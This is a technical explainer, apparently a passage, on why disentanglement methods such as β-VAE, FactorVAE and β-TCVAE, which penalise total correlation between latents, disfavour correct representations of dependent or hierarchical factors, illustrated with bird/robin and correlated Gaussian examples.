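# Why independence-based disentanglement objectives fail on dependent hierarchical factors

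## Factors, latents and what a hierarchy of factors is

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the separate attributes that produced raw data, such as images, and to keep each in its own variable. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a dataset of simple rendered scenes that vary in six attributes: the object's size, shape and colour, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle. Researchers call such attributes factors of variation, or factors. The variables that a model learns for describing a scene are its latents, and together they make up the representation.

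The most common approach to disentanglement uses no labels and trains the latents to be statistically independent, on the assumption that the factors are independent too. This assumption is false for many attributes, most clearly for those in a hierarchy. For example, every robin is a bird, so a model with one latent for "bird" and another for "robin" has two latents that depend on each other. A training method that penalises dependence therefore penalises the model for representing these factors correctly.

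### What a variational autoencoder does

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, called latents, and the decoder reconstructs the input from them. The two networks are trained together to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. Good reconstruction does not make the latents easy to interpret. If the encoder mixes shape and colour and the decoder can undo the mixing, the input can be reconstructed as well as if the latents kept them separate. *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2021) points out that individual latents are often inscrutable even when a simple process generated the data.

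The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds a model of where the data came from. Some process first drew the latents $z$ from a distribution $p(z)$, the prior, and then drew the image $x$ from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$, which the decoder supplies. The encoder now returns a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over latents instead of a single list: in the standard version, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent $j$. Ideally one would train the model to make the observed images as probable as possible, that is, to maximise $\log p(x)$. But that requires an integral over every possible $z$, which nobody can compute for a realistic network. Kingma and Welling maximise a lower bound in its place:

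$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\le\; \log p(x)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability from latents drawn from the encoder's distribution. The subtracted term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average of $\log q - \log p$ over draws from $q$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Here it pulls the encoder's distribution for each image towards the prior.

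The gap between $\mathcal{L}(x)$ and $\log p(x)$ is also a KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of the latents given the image. Raising the bound therefore tends to improve both the decoder and the encoder, as Kingma and Welling explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019).

For the prior, Kingma and Welling's worked example uses a standard Gaussian in which every latent has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of all the others. This is a factorised prior. It gives the KL term a simple closed form:

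$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

Each latent contributes its own non-negative penalty, which is zero when $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, that is, when the latent carries no information about the image. In a training step, the encoder computes the means and standard deviations, the program draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and sets $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, and the decoder reconstructs the image. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ then updates both networks. Because the noise does not depend on the encoder's outputs, the gradient can pass through the sampled $z_j$ to the encoder.

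Latents can be independent for a single image or over the whole dataset. The standard encoder makes them independent for each image, because it outputs a separate mean and standard deviation for each latent and no correlations between them. They can still be dependent over the dataset. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ rise and fall together from image to image, the two latents are dependent in the pooled distribution $q(z)$, which averages $q(z \mid x)$ over all images. Independence in $q(z)$ is what matters here, including for β-VAE and its relatives, which strengthen or split up the KL term.

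### What counts as disentangled

From here on, a representation is disentangled if each factor matches exactly one latent, up to reordering and one-to-one rescaling. Size, for example, may be stored in any latent and on a logarithmic scale, but if one latent stores size plus brightness, the representation is entangled. Ross and Doshi-Velez allow the same reordering and rescaling when they compare a learned representation with the true one. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) defines a formal counterpart, "complete disentanglement", as well as partial disentanglement for cases between a one-to-one match and a total mixture.

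That definition does not involve probability, though others do. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) said that no generally agreed definition existed and proposed one based on symmetry. Under their definition, if the transformations of the world split into separate groups, such as moving an object and recolouring it, the representation should split into parts that each respond to only one group. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) still found no widely accepted definition.

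The most influential definition of a disentangled representation goes back to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' version, such a representation separates the "distinct, independent and informative" factors, and a single latent responds to changes in one factor while staying relatively still under changes in the others. Wang and colleagues take this to imply that the latents are statistically independent. But independence is an extra requirement, because it depends on the data as well as the encoder, while whether a latent follows one factor depends on the encoder. If the factors are independent, latents that each follow a different factor are independent too, but if the factors are dependent, those latents can be dependent.

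*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) adopts a causal definition of disentanglement, which requires that the features that different latents represent do not causally affect one another. Fur colour and number of legs may be correlated across animals, because genes affect both, and still count as disentangled. A parent factor that determines whether its child can exist would not count as disentangled from that child.

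### Measuring dependence

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has about 0.811 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after one learns $Y$. Mutual information is the reduction:

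$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is the same in both directions and is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The sum on the right is a KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that $X$ and $Y$ would have if they were independent. Total correlation extends this to any number of latents:

$$TC(z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

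The total correlation of two latents equals their mutual information. It captures nonlinear dependence as well as linear, whereas the ordinary correlation coefficient measures only linear association. For example, if $X$ is distributed symmetrically around zero and $Y = X^2$, their correlation coefficient is zero even though $X$ completely determines $Y$.

The support is the set of combinations of values that can occur, however rarely, and none of these numbers measures it directly. Independent variables always have a full support, in which every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other. A missing combination therefore proves dependence, but two variables can be strongly dependent even when every combination occurs. Wang and Jordan illustrate a restricted support with a set of animal photographs in which the animal can be a rabbit and the background can be the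 sea, but never both, since (they say) rabbits cannot swim.

### Gating, influence and aggregation

Disentanglement researchers use "hierarchy" loosely. *Boxhead* (Chen, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) calls its exact definition ambiguous, and Ross and Doshi-Velez remark that some notions of hierarchy have little in common except a departure from flatness or independence. Three relations between a parent factor and its children need to be distinguished because they restrict the data in different ways.

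In gating, the child exists only for some values of the parent. Ross and Doshi-Velez compare it to a user interface in which certain sliders appear only after the user presses a particular button. In Spaceshapes, their set of synthetic images, only moons have a phase, and a ship has a jet length only if it has a jet. They also describe a medical case, in which some of the ways patients vary are specific to one type or subtype of diabetes. If one records an absent child as zero, parent and child are dependent. For example, a star cannot have a non-zero phase, so a non-zero phase shows that the shape is a moon.

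Relations between yes-or-no concepts are often the simplest form of gating. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) require a parent concept to be present whenever its child is, so "tennis" should be active wherever "tennis racket" is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) expresses the same idea with sets, where the child's examples are a subset of the parent's.

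When a parent factor influences a child factor, the child always exists and the parent shifts the child's distribution. The factors are dependent by definition, but whether any combination is impossible depends on the shape of the shift. In Almudévar and Ortega's fruit bowl example, yellow strawberries are very unlikely but possible. Boxhead, a dataset of coloured cubes, includes both rare and impossible combinations. One variant draws the hues of small squares from within 0.1 of a parent hue, which rules out hues further away. The other two use a Gaussian around the parent hue, which only makes distant hues rare, at least before the hues are rounded to a few discrete values.

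In aggregation, the parent summarises its children, as the average brightness of a picture summarises the brightness of its parts. The children together determine the parent, so the parent depends on them unless it is constant, and any combination in which the parent contradicts the summary is impossible. For example, two dark halves cannot have a bright average. The parent may still be independent of each child taken alone. If the children are two fair coin tosses and the parent records whether they match, neither toss alone gives any information about the parent, but the three variables have a total correlation of one bit, which a check on pairs would miss.

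The relation between factors in a dataset can differ from the one its makers name. Chen and colleagues define a coarse factor as the aggregate of finer ones, but their program picks the coarse hue first and samples the fine hues around it, so statistically the coarse hue influences the fine hues.

### Bird and robin

One small example will serve throughout. Take a collection of images in which "bird" is true half the time, and "robin" is true for half of the birds and never otherwise. The relation is gating, and the joint probabilities are:

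| | Robin | Not robin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Not bird | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

"Robin" is true in a quarter of the images, so its entropy is about 0.811 bits. Suppose one now learns whether the image shows a bird. Half the time the answer is no, and no uncertainty about "robin" is left. The other half of the time it is yes, and the uncertainty is that of a fair coin, 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is

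$$I(\text{bird};\text{robin}) \approx 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311 \text{ bits}$$

For the correlation, score true as 1 and false as 0. The covariance is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$, and the variances are $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac{3}{16}$. Dividing gives

$$\rho = \frac{1/8}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{3}{16}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt3} \approx 0.58$$

The zero in the table is for robins that are not birds. If the two factors were independent but had the same totals, that cell would hold one eighth of the images.

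Missing combinations are also more sensitive to noise than dependence is. If one image in a thousand is mistakenly labeled "robin" but not "bird", the mutual information falls only from 0.311 to about 0.302 bits, but all four combinations now occur, so the support is full.

A perfect representation of the example would have one latent that copies "bird" and one that copies "robin". It is disentangled, but its total correlation is 0.311 bits because the latents inherit the dependence between the factors. Almudévar and Ortega illustrate this with a banana, where a latent that encodes only the fruit's shape still carries information about its colour. They therefore replace the independence requirement with a conditional one, under which a latent should add no information about the other factors once the value of its own factor is known. The "robin" latent meets this requirement because it only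 copies its own factor.

### Reading and changing one factor at a time

Interpretability researchers, who try to make the inner workings of models understandable, want to read latents like these two and to change them. They can read them if the "bird" latent is on for both robins and sparrows and the "robin" latent separates the two. To change a latent, they set its value by hand, and the model's output should change accordingly. Grandien and colleagues argue that a large unordered set of concepts serves both purposes badly, since a user who wants to steer a model must find and adjust many related concepts at once.

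Recent work aims to control concepts at several levels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes steering the "stump" in an image of a textured tree stump independently of its "texture". *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) reports that correcting sub-concepts tends to raise a classifier's accuracy, and that broad concepts can still be corrected too. *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends such corrections to hierarchies of any depth.

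In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether one attribute can be changed inside a language model without changing others. For example, they set the internal feature that supposedly encodes a city's continent to the value it would have for Tokyo, then question the model about Paris. The Cause score measures how often the target attribute changes, here from Europe to Asia. The Isolate score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, so that people in Paris still speak French. The final score is the average of the two.

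This test is reasonable for attributes that can vary separately, but it is too strict for a child and its parent, such as a country and its continent, because the country determines the continent. If we replace Paris's country with Tokyo's, a perfect Isolate score requires the model to still place Paris in Europe, but no city is in both Japan and Europe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of attributes may not be fully separable.

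*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) addresses the same problem in classifiers that predict from human-readable concepts. Switching off "Animal" while leaving "Dog" on creates a contradiction, so the system passes the change down to every concept below the one the user switched off.

The bird and robin table shows the limits of controlling each latent separately. There are three possible states, and either of the two latents can be flipped in each, which gives six single changes. Four of them lead to another possible state. For example, a robin can become some other bird, and a bird that is not a robin can stop being a bird. The other two, switching off "bird" for a robin and switching on "robin" for something that is not a bird, lead to the empty cell unless a rule also changes the other latent. Such a rule is easy to write if "bird" and "robin" each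 have their own latent.

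## The case for independence as a training objective

Researchers wanted to recover the separate causes of the data, and they adopted independence as a training objective largely because it was a sign of separate causes that a program could compute. An algorithm trained only on unlabelled images can estimate whether its latents are independent, but it cannot check whether a latent matches a factor such as "shape", because it has no labels for the factors.

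### Factorial codes and source separation

In *Unsupervised Learning*, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow (1989) argued that a learner can form associations with logical combinations of a representation's elements, as well as with single elements, if the elements are independent. To learn that two signs together predict danger, for example, an animal needs to know how often they occur together in general. If the elements representing them are independent, this is the product of their individual frequencies, so the animal doesn't need to keep a separate count for every combination.

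Jürgen Schmidhuber turned independence into a training method in 1992. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) describes the method as penalising an autoencoder when one latent is predictable from the others.

The best mathematical support comes from source separation. Suppose several people talk at once and several microphones each record a different mixture of the voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to unmix the recordings so that the outputs are independent. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that this identifies the original sources if the mixing is linear and the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) calls this result a milestone.

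The last condition has a geometric explanation. If two independent sources are uniform between −1 and 1, their joint values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where one variable must be near zero when the other is near its extreme. The rotated variables are uncorrelated but dependent, so a test for independence can reject them. Two independent Gaussians of equal variance instead form a round cloud that looks the same under every rotation. Images are harder than either case because their factors combine nonlinearly, and independence alone does not identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture.

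Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, gives practical reasons to train for independence. In a dataset of four shapes in four colours, where each of the 16 combinations has probability 1/16, shape and colour are independent. Describing each image by its shape and colour is compact, since neither repeats information in the other, and easy for people to interpret. It also allows a model to generate combinations it has never seen. If shape and colour are dependent in a new dataset, the data distribution has changed.

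Ridgeway also describes where the assumption fails. Removing one of the 16 combinations makes shape and colour dependent. Facial hair depends on gender, so a model that treats them as independent will generate bearded women as often as bearded men. But he thinks the assumption can still help when the dependence is an accident of sampling, or when the task requires ignoring it. For example, a face-verification system should not accept an impostor for wearing the same glasses as the user, even if the user always wears them.

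### The argument for β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, applied Barlow's idea to variational autoencoders. They hypothesised that a network would learn basic visual concepts under the same pressures that neuroscientists had proposed for the brain's object-recognition pathway, including pressure to reduce redundancy and find independent components.

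One of their experiments used images of an "amoeba" with four arms. One hidden factor set the lengths of two arms together, and a second set the lengths of the other two, so some combinations of lengths never occurred. Instead of giving each arm its own latent, the network used two latents for the hidden factors and a third as a switch between two halves of one factor's range. This is a success for the independence objective because the dependent arms had shared causes, but it would be the wrong result if one wanted separate latents for a parent and its child.

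The method got its name a year later, from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. They start from a constrained problem: reconstruct the images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the factorised prior below some limit $\epsilon$. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to subtract it from the objective with a multiplier, here $\beta$:

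$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues proposed $\beta > 1$, which limits how much the latents can store and, they argued, pushes them towards independence. They modelled the world as a simulator that, if it can draw a small green apple, can also draw a small red one or a big green one. They also allowed for dependent factors, but only by letting these stay entangled in a separate group of latents.

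Higgins and colleagues distinguish independence from disentanglement. They point out that principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) can produce independent latents that match none of the factors. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, each at right angles to the others.

However, their derivation has a gap. They say that the KL term encourages the latents to be independent given the image, but the standard encoder already guarantees this at any $\beta$. If a larger $\beta$ favours independence, it must do so in the pooled distribution $q(z)$.

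### Splitting the KL term

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed how the pooled distribution enters. Average the KL term over all images and write it as an expected difference of logarithms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid x) - \log p(z)\big]$$

Now add and subtract $\log q(z)$ and $\log \prod_j q(z_j)$, which changes nothing, and group the terms in pairs:

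$$= \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{q(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\prod_j q(z_j)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The prior is factorised, so $p(z) = \prod_j p(z_j)$ and the last expectation splits into one piece per latent. The result is

$$= \underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{TC(z)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{per-latent term}}$$

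The mutual information measures how much information the latents store about the image, and the per-latent term measures how far each latent's own distribution is from its prior. The averaged KL term is the sum of three terms, none of which can be negative, so it is an upper limit on the mutual information.

A penalty computed one latent at a time can detect dependence between latents because it includes shared information more than once. For the standard encoder, the first two terms add up to $\sum_j I(x;z_j)$, the information in each latent counted separately, and total correlation is the amount of double counting. If two latents both record the same fair coin toss, each holds 1 bit. The sum is 2 bits but the pair stores only 1, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

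### What each method penalises

Kim and Mnih used a two-part version of this split to explain the main drawback of β-VAE. A larger $\beta$ penalises dependence more, but it also penalises storing information about the image, so reconstructions get worse. If $\beta$ is high enough, too little information is left to recover the factors. Later methods mostly try to encourage independence without losing this information. The table gives the weight that each objective puts on the three terms.

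| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-latent term |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| AnnealedVAE | the sum of all three is held near a target | same | same |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1, plus a penalty on covariances | 1, plus a penalty on variances |

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that Locatello and colleagues call AnnealedVAE. It replaces β-VAE's penalty with $\gamma\,|D_{\mathrm{KL}} - C|$ and raises the target $C$ during training, so that the latents can store more information as training proceeds. This is meant to make the network learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves reconstruction. Burgess and colleagues tested the idea on simple shapes, using a simplified model that received the true factors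 as input. Below about 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the model stored only position. It then added size, and by 24 nats it also stored shape and rotation. The objective has no separate term for total correlation.

FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih, does. It keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts $\gamma\,TC(z)$. The difficulty is that computing $q(z)$ exactly requires a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so they estimate the total correlation with a second network, called a discriminator:

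1. The encoder processes a batch of images, which gives a table with one row per image and one column per latent.
2. The program takes a second such table and shuffles each column separately. Each latent keeps its own distribution, but the links between latents are gone, so the rows are approximately draws from $\prod_j q(z_j)$.
3. The discriminator learns to tell original rows from shuffled ones. If $D(z)$ is its estimated probability that a row is original, then $D(z)/(1-D(z))$ estimates $q(z)/\prod_j q(z_j)$.
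4. The average logarithm of that ratio over original rows estimates the total correlation, and the encoder changes to reduce it.

If the latents copied "bird" and "robin", the discriminator could easily distinguish shuffled rows from original ones, because about an eighth of the shuffled rows would contain a robin that is not a bird and none of the original rows would. Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training.

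β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, has an equivalent objective: a weight of $\beta$ on total correlation corresponds to $\gamma = \beta - 1$ in FactorVAE. It needs no second network. For a latent vector $z$ that came from one image in a batch of $M$, out of $N$ images in all, it uses

$$\log q(z) \approx \log \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q(z \mid x_i)$$

The batch includes the image that produced $z$, and that image's density at $z$ is typically far higher than any other image's. Without that image, the estimate of $q(z)$ would usually be much too small. The estimate is still biased with it, but takes little compute.

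*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) introduces DIP-VAE, which penalises covariances between latents and pulls their variances towards 1. Variant I applies this penalty to the encoder's means, and variant II applies it to the sampled latents. The standard encoder adds independent noise to each latent, so the covariances are the same in both variants and only the variances differ. Variant I forces every latent to vary from image to image, which can split one factor over several latents if there are more latents than factors. Variant II allows a spare latent to be pure noise. Neither variant's extra penalty detects purely nonlinear dependence.

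Researchers still use independence penalties as baselines and as starting points for new methods. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) uses a β-VAE and a VAE with a total correlation penalty as baselines, and *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) sets out the β-TCVAE loss for work on physical simulations. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) presents β-VAE as a way to get interpretable factors. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) covers the whole family of methods, including one from 2025 that generalises the total correlation penalty to partial correlation. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) traces the failures of β-VAE to the loss of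 information about the image. These examples do not show how common the methods are.

### Results on independent factors

The best-known test set is dSprites, which Higgins and colleagues built for the purpose. It contains one image for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, which gives $3 \times 6 \times 40 \times 32 \times 32 = 737{,}280$ images. Drawing images uniformly from a full grid like this makes the factors exactly independent. 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes with six attributes, is also a full grid. Higgins and colleagues wanted data without confounding factors, which is sensible for a first test, but such data satisfied the method's main assumption perfectly.

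The β-VAE paper measures disentanglement on dSprites using pairs of images that share one factor while the others vary. A linear classifier has to identify the shared factor from the differences between the latents. Its accuracy was 99.23% for β-VAE with $\beta = 4$, 61.58% for an ordinary VAE, and 100% for the true factors. PCA reached 84.9%. ICA reached 42.03%, slightly less than the raw pixels, so searching for independent components with a linear method did not help here.

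Kim and Mnih then found that this measure could give a perfect score to a model that ignored rotation. On their stricter measure, which identifies the latent that varies least when a factor is fixed, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on dSprites and β-VAE about 0.73, with similar reconstruction error. Neither captured shape reliably. On 3D Shapes, the best runs of both methods scored 1.00, but both had trouble separating shape from size across repeated runs.

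The FactorVAE result is good evidence for independence as a training objective. FactorVAE adds only a total correlation penalty to an ordinary VAE, and disentanglement improved a lot with almost no loss in reconstruction. Chen and colleagues also found that, among β-TCVAE models trained with different values of $\beta$, lower average total correlation was associated with clearly better disentanglement. The relation was weaker for β-VAE.

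Chen and colleagues also tested dependent factors on computer-generated faces that varied only in pose. β-TCVAE could still separate the two pose factors and beat β-VAE, but success became less likely overall when the sampling was uneven. The test was mild because every combination of factors occurred, and the most common was only four times as likely as the rarest. With a gated child, some combinations never occur.

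Kim and Mnih acknowledged in 2018 that their definition of disentanglement "does not allow correlations among the factors or hierarchies over them", and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets. They thought it worth pursuing because even the simple case was unsolved. They also noted that low total correlation is not enough, because if every latent but one turns into noise, the total correlation is zero and the representation is useless.

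Whether these methods produce independent latents depends on which latents one measures. Locatello and colleagues trained over 14,000 models and estimated total correlation from the correlations between latents. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger penalties lowered total correlation in the sampled latents, as intended, but raised it substantially in the encoder's means, which users normally take as the representation. Noise can hide a correlation between the means. Suppose the means of two nearly unused latents each have a variance of only 0.01 and are perfectly correlated. Once the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.01.

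### A rival explanation

*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) accepts that raising $\beta$ works but calls the reason "not entirely clear". The puzzle is that a rotation can turn clean "size" and "colour" latents into two mixtures of both without making the objective any worse. The fit to the prior stays the same because the standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, and the reconstruction stays the same if the decoder undoes the rotation.

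In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) argue that VAEs disentangle because the encoder's noise is uncorrelated between latents, a choice they assume people made for convenience. Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that this choice matters, and Rolínek and colleagues worked out how.

Let $c_j$ be the direction and amount by which the decoded image changes when latent $j$ changes slightly. Noise in the latents then adds an expected squared error of about

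$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \,\|c_j\|^2$$

Less noise would improve reconstruction, but the KL term penalises small $\sigma_j$. For the latents in use, that penalty depends almost entirely on the product of the $\sigma_j$. With this product held fixed, reconstruction is best when latents with a larger effect on the image get less noise. The remaining error then depends on the product of the lengths $\|c_j\|$.

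Rotating the latents changes these lengths but not the area (or volume) the directions span. For a given area, the product of the lengths is smallest when the directions are orthogonal. Training therefore favours latents whose effects on the image are locally orthogonal. With a linear decoder, these are the PCA directions.

In the numerical example, one latent has a squared length of 50 and the other has a squared length of 3. If the product of the two standard deviations is 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the error to 52.4. The original directions are not quite orthogonal, and making them orthogonal would lower the error to about 23.2.

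To test the theory, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise, which removes the preference for any rotation. On dSprites, this model's average disentanglement score was 0.12, against 0.33 for the usual β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. Scores varied widely between runs, but the same change also lowered scores on two synthetic datasets. Among repeated runs of the usual β-VAE, those with more orthogonal directions tended to score higher.

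This is strong evidence that independence was not enough. The modified model had the same factorised prior, and its KL term still contained the total correlation, yet most of the advantage disappeared. The result does not show that independence was useless, because FactorVAE improved on the VAE by adding only a total correlation penalty. Both used the standard encoder, so the noise alone cannot explain the difference. Rolínek and colleagues say that their mechanism does not directly encourage independent latents, and that it makes sense for newer methods to add terms that do.

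Their account also doesn't explain why the position latents that Higgins and colleagues' model learned on dSprites lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. If two factors affect the image equally strongly and at right angles, rotating them leaves the directions orthogonal, so the mechanism doesn't determine which rotation the model learns. Horizontal and vertical position seem to be such a pair, since Burgess and colleagues' model always gave them equal capacity.

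The PCA mechanism would not separate dependent factors either. Suppose two positively correlated factors each control the brightness of a different pixel, and the two brightnesses have equal variance. The principal components are then the sum and the difference of the brightnesses, so a latent that follows either one mixes both factors.

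## The argument that dependence rules out the correct representation

When factors are correlated, the encoder's noise can lead a VAE to mix them, as in the example of the two pixels. An independence penalty works against the correct representation more directly. The argument has four steps:

1. Reordering latents or rescaling them one-to-one does not change their total correlation, so the correct latents have the same total correlation as the factors. If the factors are dependent, it is positive.
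2. The training objective subtracts the total correlation, multiplied by a weight such as $\beta$.
3. Some other code stores the same information about the images and has independent latents.
4. That code therefore gets a better value of the objective than the correct one.

The existence of the rival code is the part that needs proof. If every code that kept the information incurred the same penalty, the penalty would not affect which code scores best.

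Storing the factors in some less literal way does not avoid the charge. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that if two factors share information and two latents are independent, at least one latent fails to determine its factor. There is a short way to see this. If one latent determines "bird" and another determines "robin", each factor is a function of its latent, and functions of two variables cannot share more information than the variables themselves:

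$$I(\text{bird};\text{robin}) \le I(z_1;z_2)$$

Any two such latents have a total correlation of at least 0.311 bits, whether the factors are discrete or continuous, and with or without labels.

### The charge for bird and robin

To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose that each latent is on or off instead of Gaussian, that the prior probability of each latent value matches its actual frequency, and that the images differ only in these two factors. A latent adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to an image's KL term if the encoder sets it to a definite value with prior probability $p$, and adds nothing if the encoder draws it at random from the prior.

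The correct code has a "bird" latent, which is on half the time, and a "robin" latent, which is on a quarter of the time. The rival code keeps "bird" but replaces "robin" with a "kind" latent. If the image shows a bird, "kind" is on for a robin and off for any other bird. If there is no bird, the encoder turns "kind" on or off at random with equal probability. The decoder draws a robin when both latents are on, and it ignores "kind" when "bird" is off.

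| Image | Share of images | Correct code | Noise-filled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1/4 | 1 + 2 = 3 bits | 1 + 1 = 2 bits |
| Other bird | 1/4 | 1 + 0.415 = 1.415 bits | 1 + 1 = 2 bits |
| No bird | 1/2 | 1 + 0.415 = 1.415 bits | 1 + 0 = 1 bit |
| Average | | 1.811 bits | 1.5 bits |

Both codes allow perfect reconstruction, and the difference between the averages is the total correlation of the correct code, 0.311 bits. At $\beta = 4$, the value that Higgins and colleagues used on dSprites, the difference grows to about 1.25 bits per image. Part of this excess comes from images without a bird, for which the correct code uses 0.415 bits to record that there is no robin, although the "bird" latent already implies this.

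The noise-filled code's average of 1.5 bits is the lowest that any code can achieve with perfect reconstruction, because it equals the entropy of the three kinds of image. The code's "kind" latent is on half the time whether or not there is a bird, so the two latents are independent. The coin toss is necessary because two independent on-off latents that both vary produce four combinations, but there are only three kinds of image, so one kind has to occupy two combinations.

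### Two correlated Gaussian factors

Body height and foot length are an example that Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) use in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Call them $c_1$ and $c_2$, scale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that they are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$ (a number chosen for illustration). The total correlation of a code that copies them is

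$$TC = -\tfrac12 \log_2(1-\rho^2) = -\tfrac12 \log_2 0.36 \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

With $\beta = 4$ the charge is about 2.9 bits. This time the rivals need no added noise. One takes the sum and the difference:

$$z_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

The other keeps height and replaces foot length with a residual, the part of foot length that height does not predict:

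$$z_1 = c_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_2 - \rho c_1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The covariance of $c_1$ with $c_2 - \rho c_1$ is $\rho - \rho = 0$, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent. In both codes the latents are independent standard Gaussians, exactly as the prior assumes, and one can recover height and foot length from them without error. The codes differ in how their latents correlate with the factors:

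| Code | Latent | Correlation with height | Correlation with foot length | Total correlation of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | height | 1 | 0.8 | 0.74 bits |
| | foot length | 0.8 | 1 | |
| Sum and difference | sum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
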